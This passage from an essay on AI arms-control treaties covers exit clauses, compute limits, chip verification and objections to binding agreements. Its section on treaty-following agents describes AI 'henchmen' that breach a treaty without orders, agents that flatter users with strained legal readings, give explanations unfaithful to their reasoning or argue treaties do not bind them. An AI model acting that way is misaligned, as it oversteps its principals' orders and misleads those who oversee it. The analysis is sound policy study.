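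The two proposals with exit clauses use the notice period for opposite purposes. Finke wants to protect the departing state, which would need to leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider started building a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues want to protect the remaining states by requiring the departing one, during a 12-month notice period, to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them.

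This would weaken threats to leave during negotiations, as intended, but it would also make bending the rules more attractive. A government that wanted more computing power would lose most of what it already had by leaving, so it would do better to stay and argue that its new training runs were medical research. If drafters make leaving very damaging, they need to put more effort into the procedures for doubtful cases.

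Finke also wants the agreement to end after five years unless the parties extend it. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Companies would have strong financial reasons to meet those conditions only on paper, so Finke wants conditions that reflect the real level of risk even when someone is trying to game them. A drawback of the known expiry date is that companies could spend the fifth year preparing for much larger training runs.

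### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

AI agents could carry out much of the conduct that such agreements regulate. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build agents which obey their instructions unless an act would breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent would check an act in roughly these steps:

1. Look for treaty problems in its goal or its plan.
2. Find the provision that might apply and work out the plausible interpretations.
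3. If the text is unclear, consult other rules or the decisions of a body that the treaty names.
4. Estimate how likely the act is to be a breach, and refuse if the risk exceeds an agreed level.

Suppose the company in the worked example tells such an agent to start its third run. If the treaty stated only the limit, the agent might well proceed, because 8 × 10²³ is less than 10²⁴. If the treaty also stated a purpose, the agent would have grounds to refuse. If there were a joint commission, the agent could also look up its earlier decisions. So the treaty would still need good drafting, even with such an agent.

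Building AI agents to refuse to break a treaty could close some loopholes, particularly those that a government doesn't want to use. *Treaty-Following AI* warns about "henchmen", agents that break a treaty without orders because they think it will help their government. Other states could not easily tell such a breach from a deliberate violation by the government. Built-in refusal would reduce this danger and make it harder for officials to get an AI agent to do what their human staff would refuse to do or would leak to the press.

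If the government does want the loophole, the dispute will be over how to interpret the treaty. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might choose strained readings that favour its own side. Its explanation may also not reflect how it reached its answer. In one experiment that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law but relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. An agent might even reason that the treaty doesn't bind it, because treaties bind states and it isn't one. The article suggests naming the agents in the treaty and treating their conduct as that of the state that deploys them.

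Before signing, the parties could test how each other's agents would interpret the agreement by giving them a thousand invented cases and seeing where the answers differed. This is an advantage over relying on future ministers, who cannot be tested in this way. But the test would also expose, before the parties had a deal, any disagreement that ambiguous wording was meant to hide. They would also have to agree on how much legal risk an agent may take, and verify that each government kept using the agent it had submitted for testing and did not give the job to another agent or a person.

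### If one breach is too many

Most of these devices depend on states having time to argue after a doubtful act. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that no country can therefore be allowed to build it even once. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtaining nuclear weapons outside it, but in Scher and colleagues' view an AI agreement could not survive one such failure. Even a strong reply at the joint commission would not help if the dangerous model already existed.

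The agreement then depends mostly on verification. Their draft would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, with inspectors, cameras and checks on power use. Governments would track new chips from the factory and protect whistleblowers. The authors expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily, and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. At the efficiency they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete the company's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. Chips that securely report their own use would help, but the authors expect these to take another two to five years to develop.

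The objection is strong, but it applies more to when companies should explain than to whether they should. Where a mistake would be irreversible, the company should have to explain before the run starts and wait for an answer. The draft's requirement for inspectors' approval works this way. It can't catch a secret project, because a company hiding a project won't explain it, but it would stop companies from openly splitting runs, which the limit alone allows.

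The time available for argument also depends on the safety margin. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ partly because they expect models of that size to be safe with 2025 algorithms. The company in the example would use four times the limit, roughly the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, which has been public since January 2025. That breach would be serious mainly as a precedent. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve, and nobody knows exactly at what point models become dangerous.

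Verification also leaves room for disputes about meaning. If inspectors find an undeclared cluster, its owner may call it a broken stockpile or a university laboratory, and someone has to decide. A wrong decision could start a war, because the draft lets a party sabotage or bomb facilities, as a last resort, where there is "credible evidence" that anyone is building superintelligence in violation of its terms. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The council reviews the attack afterwards, by consensus, so an American or Chinese attacker could apparently block a finding against itself.

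The draft links this permission to the right of self-defence and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action, a reading of the UN Charter that the Non-Aligned Movement rejects. After the American letters on Iran, it is easy to imagine a government citing such a clause to attack a rival's data centres for other reasons. Critics could then quote the ban on using the clause as a pretext for regime change, but probably too late to protect the data centres.

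### The case for signing nothing

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, think the United States should not accept any binding limits. They argue that states cheat when their security is at stake, that authoritarian governments would never feel bound, and that rivals would catch up with or overtake America if it slowed down. They support talks on AI safety but would rely on American leadership in the technology to protect the country.

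They criticize treaties that promise "safe" or "fair" AI without saying who decides what those words mean. A limit set in FLOP largely avoids this problem, although a purpose clause brings some of it back. Their argument about monitoring is harder to answer. They doubt that any government would give a rival the deep access to models, data and code needed to check compliance. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require much of this access, and the drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British and American institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but opening a laboratory to an ally is very different from opening it to Chinese inspectors.

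The claim that threatened states cheat is less decisive, because both superpowers bent the ABM Treaty and still used it to put pressure on each other. But much of the pressure on the American government came from its own Senate, and the Chinese government faces no comparable legislature. A duty to explain may therefore constrain the United States more than China, and this supports McBride and Thierer's case. To make the duty more equal, drafters would have to rely less on public embarrassment and more on records that the other side's inspectors could check. That would require the access that McBride and Thierer expect governments to refuse.
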